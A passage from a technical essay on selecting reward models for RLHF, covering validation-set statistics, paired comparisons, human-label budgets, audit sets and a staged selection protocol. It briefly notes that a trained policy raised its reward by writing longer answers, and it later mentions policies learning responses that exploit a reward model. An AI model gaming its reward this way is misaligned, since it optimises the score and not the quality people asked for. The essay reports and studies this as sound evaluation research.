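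- *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), the paper on Frick and colleagues' benchmark, found a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and trained policies among the top reward models.
- *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters under one training recipe. The largest gave the best chatbot, but a higher RewardBench score did not reliably do so. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the policy tended to raise its score by writing longer answers.
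- *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before judging. Accuracy had correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the trained policies' performance. On one benchmark, all the reward models scored between 73% and 76%, a range so narrow that 400 pairs could not put them in order. A score that also checked the written reasons reached a correlation of 0.95 there, which is impressive if it holds up elsewhere.

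The most direct recent test is *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), which trained four language models against each of 13 reward models, three times each, and measured the gain with another reward model as the gold standard. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain stayed below 0.4 for every language model and was sometimes negative. With 13 reward models, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.29, so the individual values are rough, but nothing in them suggests that accuracy predicts the gain well.

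### Why a less accurate reward model can teach better

Shang and colleagues also offer an explanation. Every misranking lowers accuracy by the same amount, but some affect training more than others. An error on a response the policy almost never writes has almost no effect. An error on a bad response usually has almost no effect either if its score is below the policy's current average, because training will discourage the response anyway.

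Some reward errors help the policy learn. In one simulation, the best response had a reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8, and all the others had −1. The policy was initially more likely to write the mediocre response than the best one. With accurate rewards, it moved almost entirely to the mediocre response and got stuck there for a long time. When the researchers wrongly gave the mediocre response −1, the policy went straight to the best one.

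An adjusted version of accuracy does not count a misranking as an error if the rejected response scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than plain accuracy did, but still poorly.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows that training progresses slowly if a reward model assigns nearly the same score to everything the policy writes. Accuracy doesn't measure this, because it stays the same when all the scores for a prompt move closer together without changing order. The same reward model may also separate one policy's responses well and another's badly, so the best candidate depends on the policy, and leaderboards that ignore the policy can't account for this.

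### Good average scores, bad choices

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that even best-of-$N$, despite the correlation of 0.87, can go wrong when the test measures the wrong kind of agreement. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Across all the responses, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would accept. But when those scores decided which of the four responses to return, the gain over a random choice was only 21% of what a perfect choice would have achieved. GPT-5 picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

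Ranking the responses to one prompt is a different task from scoring responses across prompts. Some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor answers from all of them. A judge that notices this agrees with the reference scores overall, but the information is useless for choosing among four answers to the same prompt. To separate the two, Landesberg split each score into the prompt's average and the response's deviation from it:

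$$S_{x,i} = \mu_x + \varepsilon_{x,i}$$

Best-of-$N$ depends only on the deviations $\varepsilon$. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores, and the two sets of deviations had a correlation of only 0.27. Agreement within prompts therefore accounts for about 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47, and agreement about prompts accounts for the rest.

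Ties made the problem worse. The judge used only about 20 different scores, so two responses to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. On a set of 7,000 pairs, asking it to compare two responses directly cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible gain achieved from 21% to 61%. That set included 500 very easy pairs, which make both figures look better. In a stricter test with four responses and a fixed budget, direct comparison did worse than scoring each response separately.

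Rescaling the scores didn't help either. Calibration that preserved their order raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average across five judges but left the quality of the choices essentially unchanged, because the order determines which response is chosen.

Accuracy on preference pairs avoids part of this problem, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, but easy pairs can still inflate it. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad response to each prompt, agreement on which of two responses was better rose from 68% to 88%, although the judge was no better at telling similar responses apart. Validation pairs often come from models of very different strength, whereas drafts for best-of-$N$ come from a single model and are much more alike. In a small pilot with four drafts from one model on 24 prompts, the overall correlation was 0.70, but selecting drafts with the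 judge achieved only 2% of the possible gain.

Landesberg tested judges on fixed responses and did not train any policies. Reward models also give finer scores than a judge that answers in round numbers, so ties should matter less for them.

### More pairs, better pairs or fewer candidates

A larger validation set measures each candidate's accuracy more precisely. If accuracy on those pairs is only loosely related to the quality of the trained policy, however, even a precise measurement is a poor guide to which candidate will produce the best policy. Suppose again that 100 candidates have a spread of 1 point in true accuracy around 75%, with independent errors. Let $r$ be the correlation between true accuracy and policy quality. With normal distributions, the chosen candidate's policy is expected to beat the average one by $r\,h\,\kappa_K$ standard deviations of policy quality, where $h$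 is the square root of the reliability. For a direct test of trained policies, $r$ is 1, and the table assumes a reliability of 0.8.

| How the team chooses | Lead if $r = 0.6$ | Lead if $r = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of 100 candidates on 400 pairs | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Accuracy of 100 candidates on 1,600 pairs | 1.02 | 0.51 |
| Accuracy of 100 candidates on unlimited pairs | 1.51 | 0.75 |
| Trained policies for 3 random candidates | 0.76 | 0.76 |
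| Trained policies for 5 random candidates | 1.04 | 1.04 |

More pairs are well worth having if $r$ is 0.6, as in the PPO experiments of Wen and colleagues. But an $r$ of 0.3 fits the newer results better, and at that value, training policies with three randomly chosen candidates works as well as knowing the exact accuracy of all 100.

Training policies takes far more compute than benchmarking reward models. At the rates Malik and colleagues report, running their benchmark on 100 reward models takes about 13 GPU-hours, and five PPO runs take 3,840. Judging the finished policies takes additional work. Frick and colleagues trained one policy for each of nine reward models, using DPO, which learns directly from preference pairs and needs less compute than PPO, and collected 12,190 human votes to compare them. Few teams could do this for more than a handful of reward models.

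Choosing better validation pairs takes fewer resources. Wen and colleagues found that for PPO, reward model accuracy best predicted the policy's performance when measured on pairs of a top-ranked and a middling response, presumably because the policy soon stops producing bad responses during training. For best-of-$N$, pairs of a middling and a poor response worked better. Replacing the prompts with paraphrases steadily weakened the PPO correlation. In best-of-$N$ sampling on mathematics prompts, accuracy on mathematics pairs had a correlation of 0.61 with the result, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for pairs on other subjects. Taking the responses from the policy itself did not consistently help.

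*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) likewise reports that pairs built around individual users' preferences predicted policies for that purpose much better than general benchmarks did.

Moving pairs from training to validation may do little harm. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the design of Gao and colleagues with newer models and varied the number of training comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score that best-of-$N$ could reach grew very slowly, roughly as $\sqrt{\ln M}$. On that curve, moving 2,000 of 20,000 pairs from training to validation lowers the score by about 1.6% of the gap between the scores for the smallest and largest training sets. The labels came from a reward model, so results with human preferences could differ.

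Aouad and colleagues also warn teams with little training data that the amount of optimization a reward model can support, measured as KL divergence, grows only with the logarithm of $M$. A validation score doesn't reveal this limit, so the team has to look for the peak by checking the policy itself during optimization.

The best-of-$N$ test is a middle option between measuring pair accuracy and running full training. A team generates 16 responses to each of 500 prompts once and has their quality checked once, by a program where the answers are verifiable. Every candidate then scores the same 8,000 responses, which takes about as long as a run of *RewardBench 2*, and the team compares the quality of the responses each candidate scores highest for each prompt. This directly measures how well a candidate selects responses in best-of-$N$ sampling. The test can mislead badly for PPO, as the Llama-based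 reward models showed, so a team that plans to use PPO should first drop candidates built on a different model from the policy and then use its few training runs on the best remaining candidates.

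## A selection protocol for an alignment pipeline

An alignment team with a limited label budget needs to find a good candidate, check that it beats the reward model it already has, and measure by how much. One set of pairs can't serve all these purposes, because the search inflates the scores on whatever pairs it uses. The protocol below therefore uses separate pairs for searching, comparing and measuring:

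1. Write down the target distribution and the smallest gain worth having.
2. Name a default candidate.
3. Log every score that anyone looks at.
4. Search on a large machine-labeled development set.
5. Freeze a shortlist of three to five candidates.
6. Compare them with each other and the default on new pairs with human labels.
7. Measure the winner against the default once, on an untouched audit set.
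8. Keep the default unless the audit shows a clear gain.

Each step has a good statistical reason, but nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence on reward models.

### Before the search

The target distribution consists of the prompts and responses that the reward model will judge. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only the current policy's responses to the training prompts, so its accuracy on very different pairs can mislead, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* points out. The team should also decide at this step whether the reward model is for best-of-$N$ or PPO, since the best candidate may differ.

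The smallest useful gain determines how many pairs the team needs. If a reward model's errors are independent noise, raising its accuracy from 75% to 77% increases the benefit of best-of-$N$ by about 6%. A team that wouldn't replace its reward model for a 6% increase doesn't need enough pairs to detect smaller gains.

The default is the reward model the team will use if the search finds nothing better. It could be the current reward model or the better parent of the merges. The team has to choose it before seeing any new scores, because a default chosen afterwards could itself be a candidate that scored well by chance.

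The log should record every candidate scored, including failed runs, extra seeds and "quick looks". For each candidate, it should store which pairs the candidate got right, not just the total. Sixty candidates on 4,000 pairs produce only 240,000 zeros and ones, and the team can use these to work out how much the candidates' errors overlap. Totals alone were not enough to determine this overlap for the 58 merges that Li and colleagues scored.

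### How many pairs a comparison needs

Each pair gets a value of $+1$ if only the new candidate is right, $-1$ if only the default is right, and 0 otherwise. The average over $n$ pairs is the measured gain. If the true gain is $\delta$ and a share $q$ of the pairs is discordant, the variance of one value is $q - \delta^2$. For small gains this is close to $q$, so the standard error of the measured gain is about $\sqrt{q/n}$.

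A measured gain is significant at the two-sided 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true gain has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher. Setting $\delta = 2.8\sqrt{q/n}$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,q}{\delta^2}.$$

If 10% of the pairs are discordant, detecting a 1-point gain requires 7,840 pairs, a 2-point gain about 1,960, and a 4-point gain about 490.

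The number of pairs a comparison needs depends on how often the two candidates disagree. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) applies this formula to systems that answer questions about videos. For two systems that disagreed on 35 of 200 questions (17.5%), the smallest detectable difference in accuracy was about 8.3 points. Other systems in the study disagreed on only 2.5 to 7.5% of the questions, so much smaller differences were detectable.

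Closely related models can disagree on fewer than 10% of items. In *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark of how well systems route requests in twelve languages, the top five fine-tuned systems disagreed on 3.6% of items on average. Even so, the 322 test items were too few to separate these systems reliably at the 1% level. That would have required a gap of 3.6 points, and the largest gap was 2.8.

Standard sample-size calculators can be badly wrong here. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an example in which comparing two models with accuracies of 65% and 60% and an error correlation of $\rho = 0.3$ requires 1,028 shared test items. Three of the five formulas and tools it checks give 515 if the user takes the result for separate test sets and multiplies it by $1-\rho$. Ignoring that the models share test items leads to the opposite error, and in a typical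 comparison on a public leaderboard it gave about twice as many items as necessary.

The formula also assumes that pairs are independent. Kotawala tested the nine comparisons between neighboring entries in one top ten, using a benchmark of 12,032 questions. The test could not separate four of them when it treated the questions as independent, and six when it allowed for similarity between questions on the same subject. A team that builds several pairs from each prompt should therefore count prompts rather than pairs, to be safe.

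### Labeling only the disagreements

Two reward models are both right or both wrong when they prefer the same response, and exactly one is right when they disagree. The team can therefore count the pairs on which they disagree before labeling any, and pay people to label only those. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, use this idea in a system that tests each new version of a model before accepting it.

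The number of labels is then $nq$, or about $7.84\,(q/\delta)^2$. The table gives the number of pairs to score, with the number of human labels in parentheses:

| Discordant share | 1-point gain | 2-point gain | 4-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,920 (196) | 980 (49) | 245 (12) |
| 10% | 7,840 (784) | 1,960 (196) | 490 (49) |
| 15% | 11,760 (1,764) | 2,940 (441) | 735 (110) |

The measured gain stays unbiased because the unlabeled pairs would have added exactly zero. Labeling only the most interesting disagreements would bias it, so people have to label all the disagreements or a random sample of them.

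The formula becomes unreliable when very few pairs are discordant. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing language models for unfairness, calculates the power of the exact test instead. For the test to detect the difference 80% of the time, the better candidate has to win 80% of discordant pairs in the long run if there are 20 of them, and 96% if there are six. For any subset with fewer than 25 pairs, the protocol gives an interval but no verdict, which is a sensible rule for results by subject too.

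Discordant pairs are probably harder than average, and people may label them less reliably. If annotators mislabel 20% of them at random, the measured gain shrinks to 60% of the true one and the team needs 2.8 times as many pairs. At that error rate, labeling three pairs once each is more informative than labeling one pair three times.

Other methods choose the most informative examples to label. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) uses the agreement between candidates to decide what to label next, and reduced the labeling needed to find the best classifier by more than 70% compared with the previous best method. A similar method for language models, in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025), needed 15 to 82% fewer labels than the strongest alternative, depending on the dataset. These methods are suitable for comparing shortlisted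 candidates but not for the audit, because a score on specially chosen examples doesn't estimate accuracy on ordinary ones.

### A budget of 1,200 labels

Suppose a team has 60 merges and can afford 1,200 human labels. The merges' true accuracies average 75% with a spread of 1 point, any two candidates disagree on 10% of pairs, and the default is as accurate as the average merge. The team has decided that a gain below 1.5 points is not worth having. It could divide the work like this:

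| Stage | Candidates | Pairs scored | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 60 merges | 4,000 | None (a judge labels the pairs) |
| Comparison | 4 merges and the default | 3,000 | About 600, wherever the five are not unanimous |
| Audit | The winner and the default | 4,000 | About 400 where the two disagree, 200 where they agree |

The 600 labels for the comparison follow from the 10% disagreement rate between two candidates. Five candidates can be matched two at a time in ten ways, so each response pair produces one disagreement on average. A 4–1 split produces four disagreements and a 3–2 split produces six, so the candidates split on 17 to 25% of the response pairs. The table assumes 20%.

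At the speed Malik and colleagues report for 8-billion-parameter reward models, all the scoring takes about 9 GPU-hours. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) estimates that a human preference label costs $1.30 to $1.55, based on crowdworker pay for a 2022 dataset, and that generating and labeling a pair by machine costs 1 to 2 cents. The 1,200 human labels would then cost up to about $1,900, or far more if experts did the labeling, and the 11,000 pairs would cost up to about $210.

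The next table compares this plan with two simpler ones. It shows the chosen merge's true accuracy minus the average merge's, in points. The judge mislabels 15% of the pairs in both columns. In the last column, some candidates also share more of the judge's mistakes than others, which adds a spread of 1 point to the machine-labeled scores.

| How the team chooses | Judge's mistakes are random | Some candidates share them |
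|---|---|---|
| Top scorer on the 4,000 machine-labeled pairs | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Top scorer on 1,200 random human-labeled pairs | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Shortlist of four, then the 600-label comparison | 2.1 | 1.8 |

(These are approximations based on normal distributions, and they assume that the human labels are correct.)

Spending all 1,200 labels on selection produces a merge about as good as the protocol's. But the top score then overstates the winner's lead by 0.8 points on average, and by more if the search adapts to the scores. The team also has no pairs left to check whether the winner beats the default. The protocol uses half of its labels for the audit. These labels don't improve the chosen merge, but they let the team measure its lead without bias and make a sound decision about whether to switch.

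The human comparison mainly protects against a biased judge. If the judge's mistakes are random, the team can find an equally good merge using the machine-labeled pairs alone, but it can't know in advance whether they are random. Doubling the shortlist to eight changes the results in the last row by only about 0.1 points, up in one column and down in the other.

The comparison stage needs no significance test. The team takes the highest scorer of the five, and if that is the default, it can stop and save the audit set for another search. Otherwise, the audit makes only one comparison, so its 5% error rate needs no correction for the 60 merges.

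With 4,000 pairs, the audit detects a true gain of 1.4 points 80% of the time and a gain of 1.8 points about 95% of the time. If the team had instead labeled 600 random pairs, a 1.8-point gain would have passed only about 29% of the time, so 600 labels are enough only because the team uses them on disagreements.

The budget is too small for several other questions:

- It can't reliably rank the shortlist. Two merges have to differ by 1.6 points for the 3,000 comparison pairs to separate them 80% of the time, and the leaders will usually be closer than that.
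- It can't confirm a half-point gain, which would take about 31,000 pairs and 3,100 labels.
- It says little about individual subjects. If 15% of the audit pairs are about mathematics, only a gain of about 3.6 points in mathematics would be detectable.
- It measures accuracy itself only roughly. The 200 labels on agreed pairs are there for this purpose, and they give an interval of about ±5 points, compared with ±1 for the gain. Combining them with the judge's labels, for example with PPI++, could narrow that to about ±4.

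If the default is 1 point better than the average merge, the chosen merge's real gain over the default is only about 0.8 to 1.1 points, and the audit will miss gains of that size about half the time. This is acceptable because the team has already decided it doesn't need gains this small.

### How large the audit has to be

Hu and Tang tested a small audit on their loops, in which models rewrite their own instructions. They used items not used for selection to score the starting instruction and the one in use after 19 generations. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error of the audit's measured gain, in points, for different selection set sizes.

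| How the gain was measured | 16 selection items | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the selection set itself | 15.5 | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| On 16 audit items | 10.7 | 11.9 | 12.3 |
| On 64 audit items | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| On 128 audit items | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

The gain measured on the 16 selection items was too high by 10.8 points on average. An audit on 64 items removed this bias and cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The audit took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the loop had already used to score candidates.

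An error of 5.7 points is still nearly as large as the average real gain in those runs, 6.2 points. Such an audit would be enough to show that an apparent 20-point gain was mostly luck, but not to confirm a 2-point gain. Hu and Tang estimate that confirming a gain of a few points would take a few hundred items.

With 256 selection items, the 64-item audit was less accurate than the inflated score it was meant to correct. An audit replaces bias with sampling error, so a small audit can make the estimate worse when the bias is small. In the budget example, the audit's standard error is 0.5 points, and the inflation would be at least 0.8 points if all the labels went into selection. An audit on 400 random pairs would have a standard error of 1.6 points, twice that inflation.

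### When the leaders are too close to separate

To show that two candidates are equally good, a team has to rule out differences larger than some margin $m$ in either direction. Finding no significant difference isn't enough. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for the number of items needed, which is 1,546 for a 2-point margin when the share of discordant pairs, $q$, is 10%. That formula seems too optimistic, because the test can fail on either side. Even if the candidates are exactly equal, a test with 1,546 pairs would confirm that they are within the margin only about 60% of the time. Reaching 80% takes about $8.6\,q/m^2$, or 2,140 pairs.

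A team often doesn't need to work out which of two similar merges is better. If two merges disagree on 1% of pairs, their accuracy can't differ by more than 1 point, so when the smallest useful gain is 1.5 points, only one of them needs a place on the shortlist. The best-scoring merges are often near-copies of each other, and this rule keeps them from filling the shortlist without requiring any labels.

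The team can also average candidates instead of choosing one. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) trained ten reward models under identical conditions and found that they differed in both their scores and which responses they ranked higher. Part of the difference between two candidates therefore comes from randomness in training, and averaging should cancel some of it. Averaging the parameters produces one model that takes no more compute to run than a single candidate. Averaging the outputs of four models takes four times the compute, and the team first has to put their scores on a common scale.

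In the budget example, the four shortlisted merges are on average 1.7 points better than the typical merge if the judge's mistakes are random, and 1.0 points better if some candidates share them. If linear mode connectivity holds, as it did in *WARM*, an equal-weight average of the four is at least that good. The merge chosen by human comparison is 2.1 or 1.8 points better than the typical merge, respectively, so averaging would have to add 0.4 to 0.8 points to match it. That could happen, but a team shouldn't count on it. If the labels run out and two candidates are still tied, averaging them is at least as good as picking one at random.

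It is best to make the average before the comparison, so that the team can score it as another candidate on the shortlist. If the team instead averages the top scorers afterwards, the luck that raised their scores also raises the average's score, and only the audit can measure it fairly.

### Automated merge search

An evolutionary or Bayesian search can use the development set any number of times, but the search program should have no access to the comparison and audit pairs. The team should fix the number of merges or the compute budget in advance, so that nobody stops the search when a score is high by chance or extends it after a disappointing audit.

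Machine labeling makes a second development set practical. The team runs the search on one set, scores the best 20 merges on the other, and builds the shortlist from those scores. For 8-billion-parameter models and 4,000 pairs, this second scoring takes less than 3 GPU-hours. It removes the inflation from chance that built up during the search, but not the judge's bias. Savings elsewhere can easily offset the extra compute, since *Model Merging* (2026) reports that the *MERGE³* method reduces the compute needed for scoring roughly 50-fold.

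A search can also raise its score at the expense of abilities the score doesn't measure. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* warns that a single score can miss a loss of instruction-following ability, which often accompanies gains in specialized knowledge. *DogeRM*'s mathematics merge similarly lost accuracy on hard chat questions. The team should therefore set a minimum score on a few other subjects before the search begins, and drop any merge that falls below it before making the shortlist.

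The log should also record each merge's settings and random seed, without which the team can't rebuild a merge that dropped parameters at random.

### When to retire a validation set

Renggli and colleagues decide in advance how many times a test set may be used. After the last permitted use, their system raises an alarm, the team supplies a new test set, and the developers get the old one for their own experiments.

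The number of examples needed depends on what the developers learn from the tests. If they see "pass" or "fail" after each of 32 tests, measuring accuracy to within 5 percentage points with 99.99% reliability takes 6,279 examples. If they retire the set as soon as one model passes, about 2,500 are enough, for the same reason as in the Generic Holdout.

In the protocol, each set has a simple limit:

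- The audit set serves for one decision. Once the team has seen the result, its next candidates may depend on it.
- The comparison set serves for one shortlist. If several searches have to share it, the team needs a guarded holdout.
- The development set can stay in use until better scores on it stop leading to better scores on new pairs.

The team can add retired pairs to the development set and use their human labels to estimate how often the judge is wrong. But people labeled mostly pairs on which particular candidates disagreed, so an error rate from those pairs alone would probably be too high. The team can help correct this by including the 200 labels on audit pairs on which the candidates agreed, and weighting each group by its share of all pairs.

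### What to publish

A reader needs enough information to judge how much luck the top score could contain. Here is a report for the budget example, with invented but typical results:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Candidates scored | 60 merges, including those dropped early |
| Default | Current reward model, named before the search |
| Development set | 4,000 pairs, labeled by a language model (name and version) |
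| Comparison set | 3,000 pairs, about 600 human labels |
| Audit set | 4,000 pairs, 600 human labels, used once |
| Selection score | 69.3% agreement with the judge (default: 67.5%) |
| Discordant audit pairs | 400, of which the merge won 238 and the default 162 |
| Gain on the audit set | 1.9 points (95% interval 0.9 to 2.9) |
| Accuracy on the audit set | 76% (95% interval 71 to 81%) |
| Decision rule | Switch if the whole interval for the gain is above zero |

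The selection score is lower than the audit score because of the judge's wrong labels.

Kotawala also proposes the resolution ratio, which is the number of test items divided by the number needed to detect a gap of the observed size. In this example it is about 1.8. A ratio below 1 means the test was too small for such a gap, even if the result was significant. Two well-known language models differed by 0.46 points on a benchmark with 10,042 questions. One version of the significance test gave $p = 0.049$ and another gave 0.054, and the ratio was about one half.

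### Objections

The most obvious objection is cost. In the example, the human labels cost less than $2,000 at crowdworker prices, and the scoring takes about 9 GPU-hours, compared with 768 for one of Malik and colleagues' PPO runs. The cost is harder to justify for a reward model that a team will use once, for a small experiment. That team can skip the audit if it publishes the score as a selection score rather than as the model's accuracy.

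The protocol also adds delay, since nobody can label disagreements until the shortlist exists. At two minutes per label, 1,200 labels take 40 hours, about a day for five people. The team can write the instructions and collect the unlabeled pairs while the search runs. It can also start training a policy with the winner of the comparison while people label the audit pairs, and stop if the audit fails.

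Keeping the default can discard real improvements. Hu and Tang found that requiring stronger evidence at every step of a loop did not help, but the protocol applies this stricter standard only once, after a search that could follow any promising score. The 5% level is still a convention. If switching has no drawbacks and the default has no special merit, the team does better on average by taking whichever candidate scores higher on the audit. Keeping the default makes more sense if the team has already tuned its PPO settings to it or knows its weaknesses.

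Drift is the hardest objection to answer. Users' requests change over time and the policy's responses change during training, so an audit set can be out of date within months. *Not Your Grandfathers Test Set* (2020) proposes a way to keep a test set current. Its method predicts the model's performance on new unlabeled data and resamples the test set to match, which reduced labeling by 80 to 100% in the paper's experiments. Those experiments predate today's reward models, and the prediction could fail on the unfamiliar responses that a policy learns to produce to exploit a reward model.

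To detect drift, Renggli and colleagues suggest keeping one model fixed and testing it on new sets over time. The default is a natural choice for the fixed model. Detecting a 5-point change in its accuracy takes about 1,200 labels in each of two batches, so an occasional sample of 100 pairs will miss all but very large changes. Measuring how often the default and the chosen merge disagree needs no labels, so the team can do it every day. A sudden rise in disagreement would be a good reason to run a new audit.
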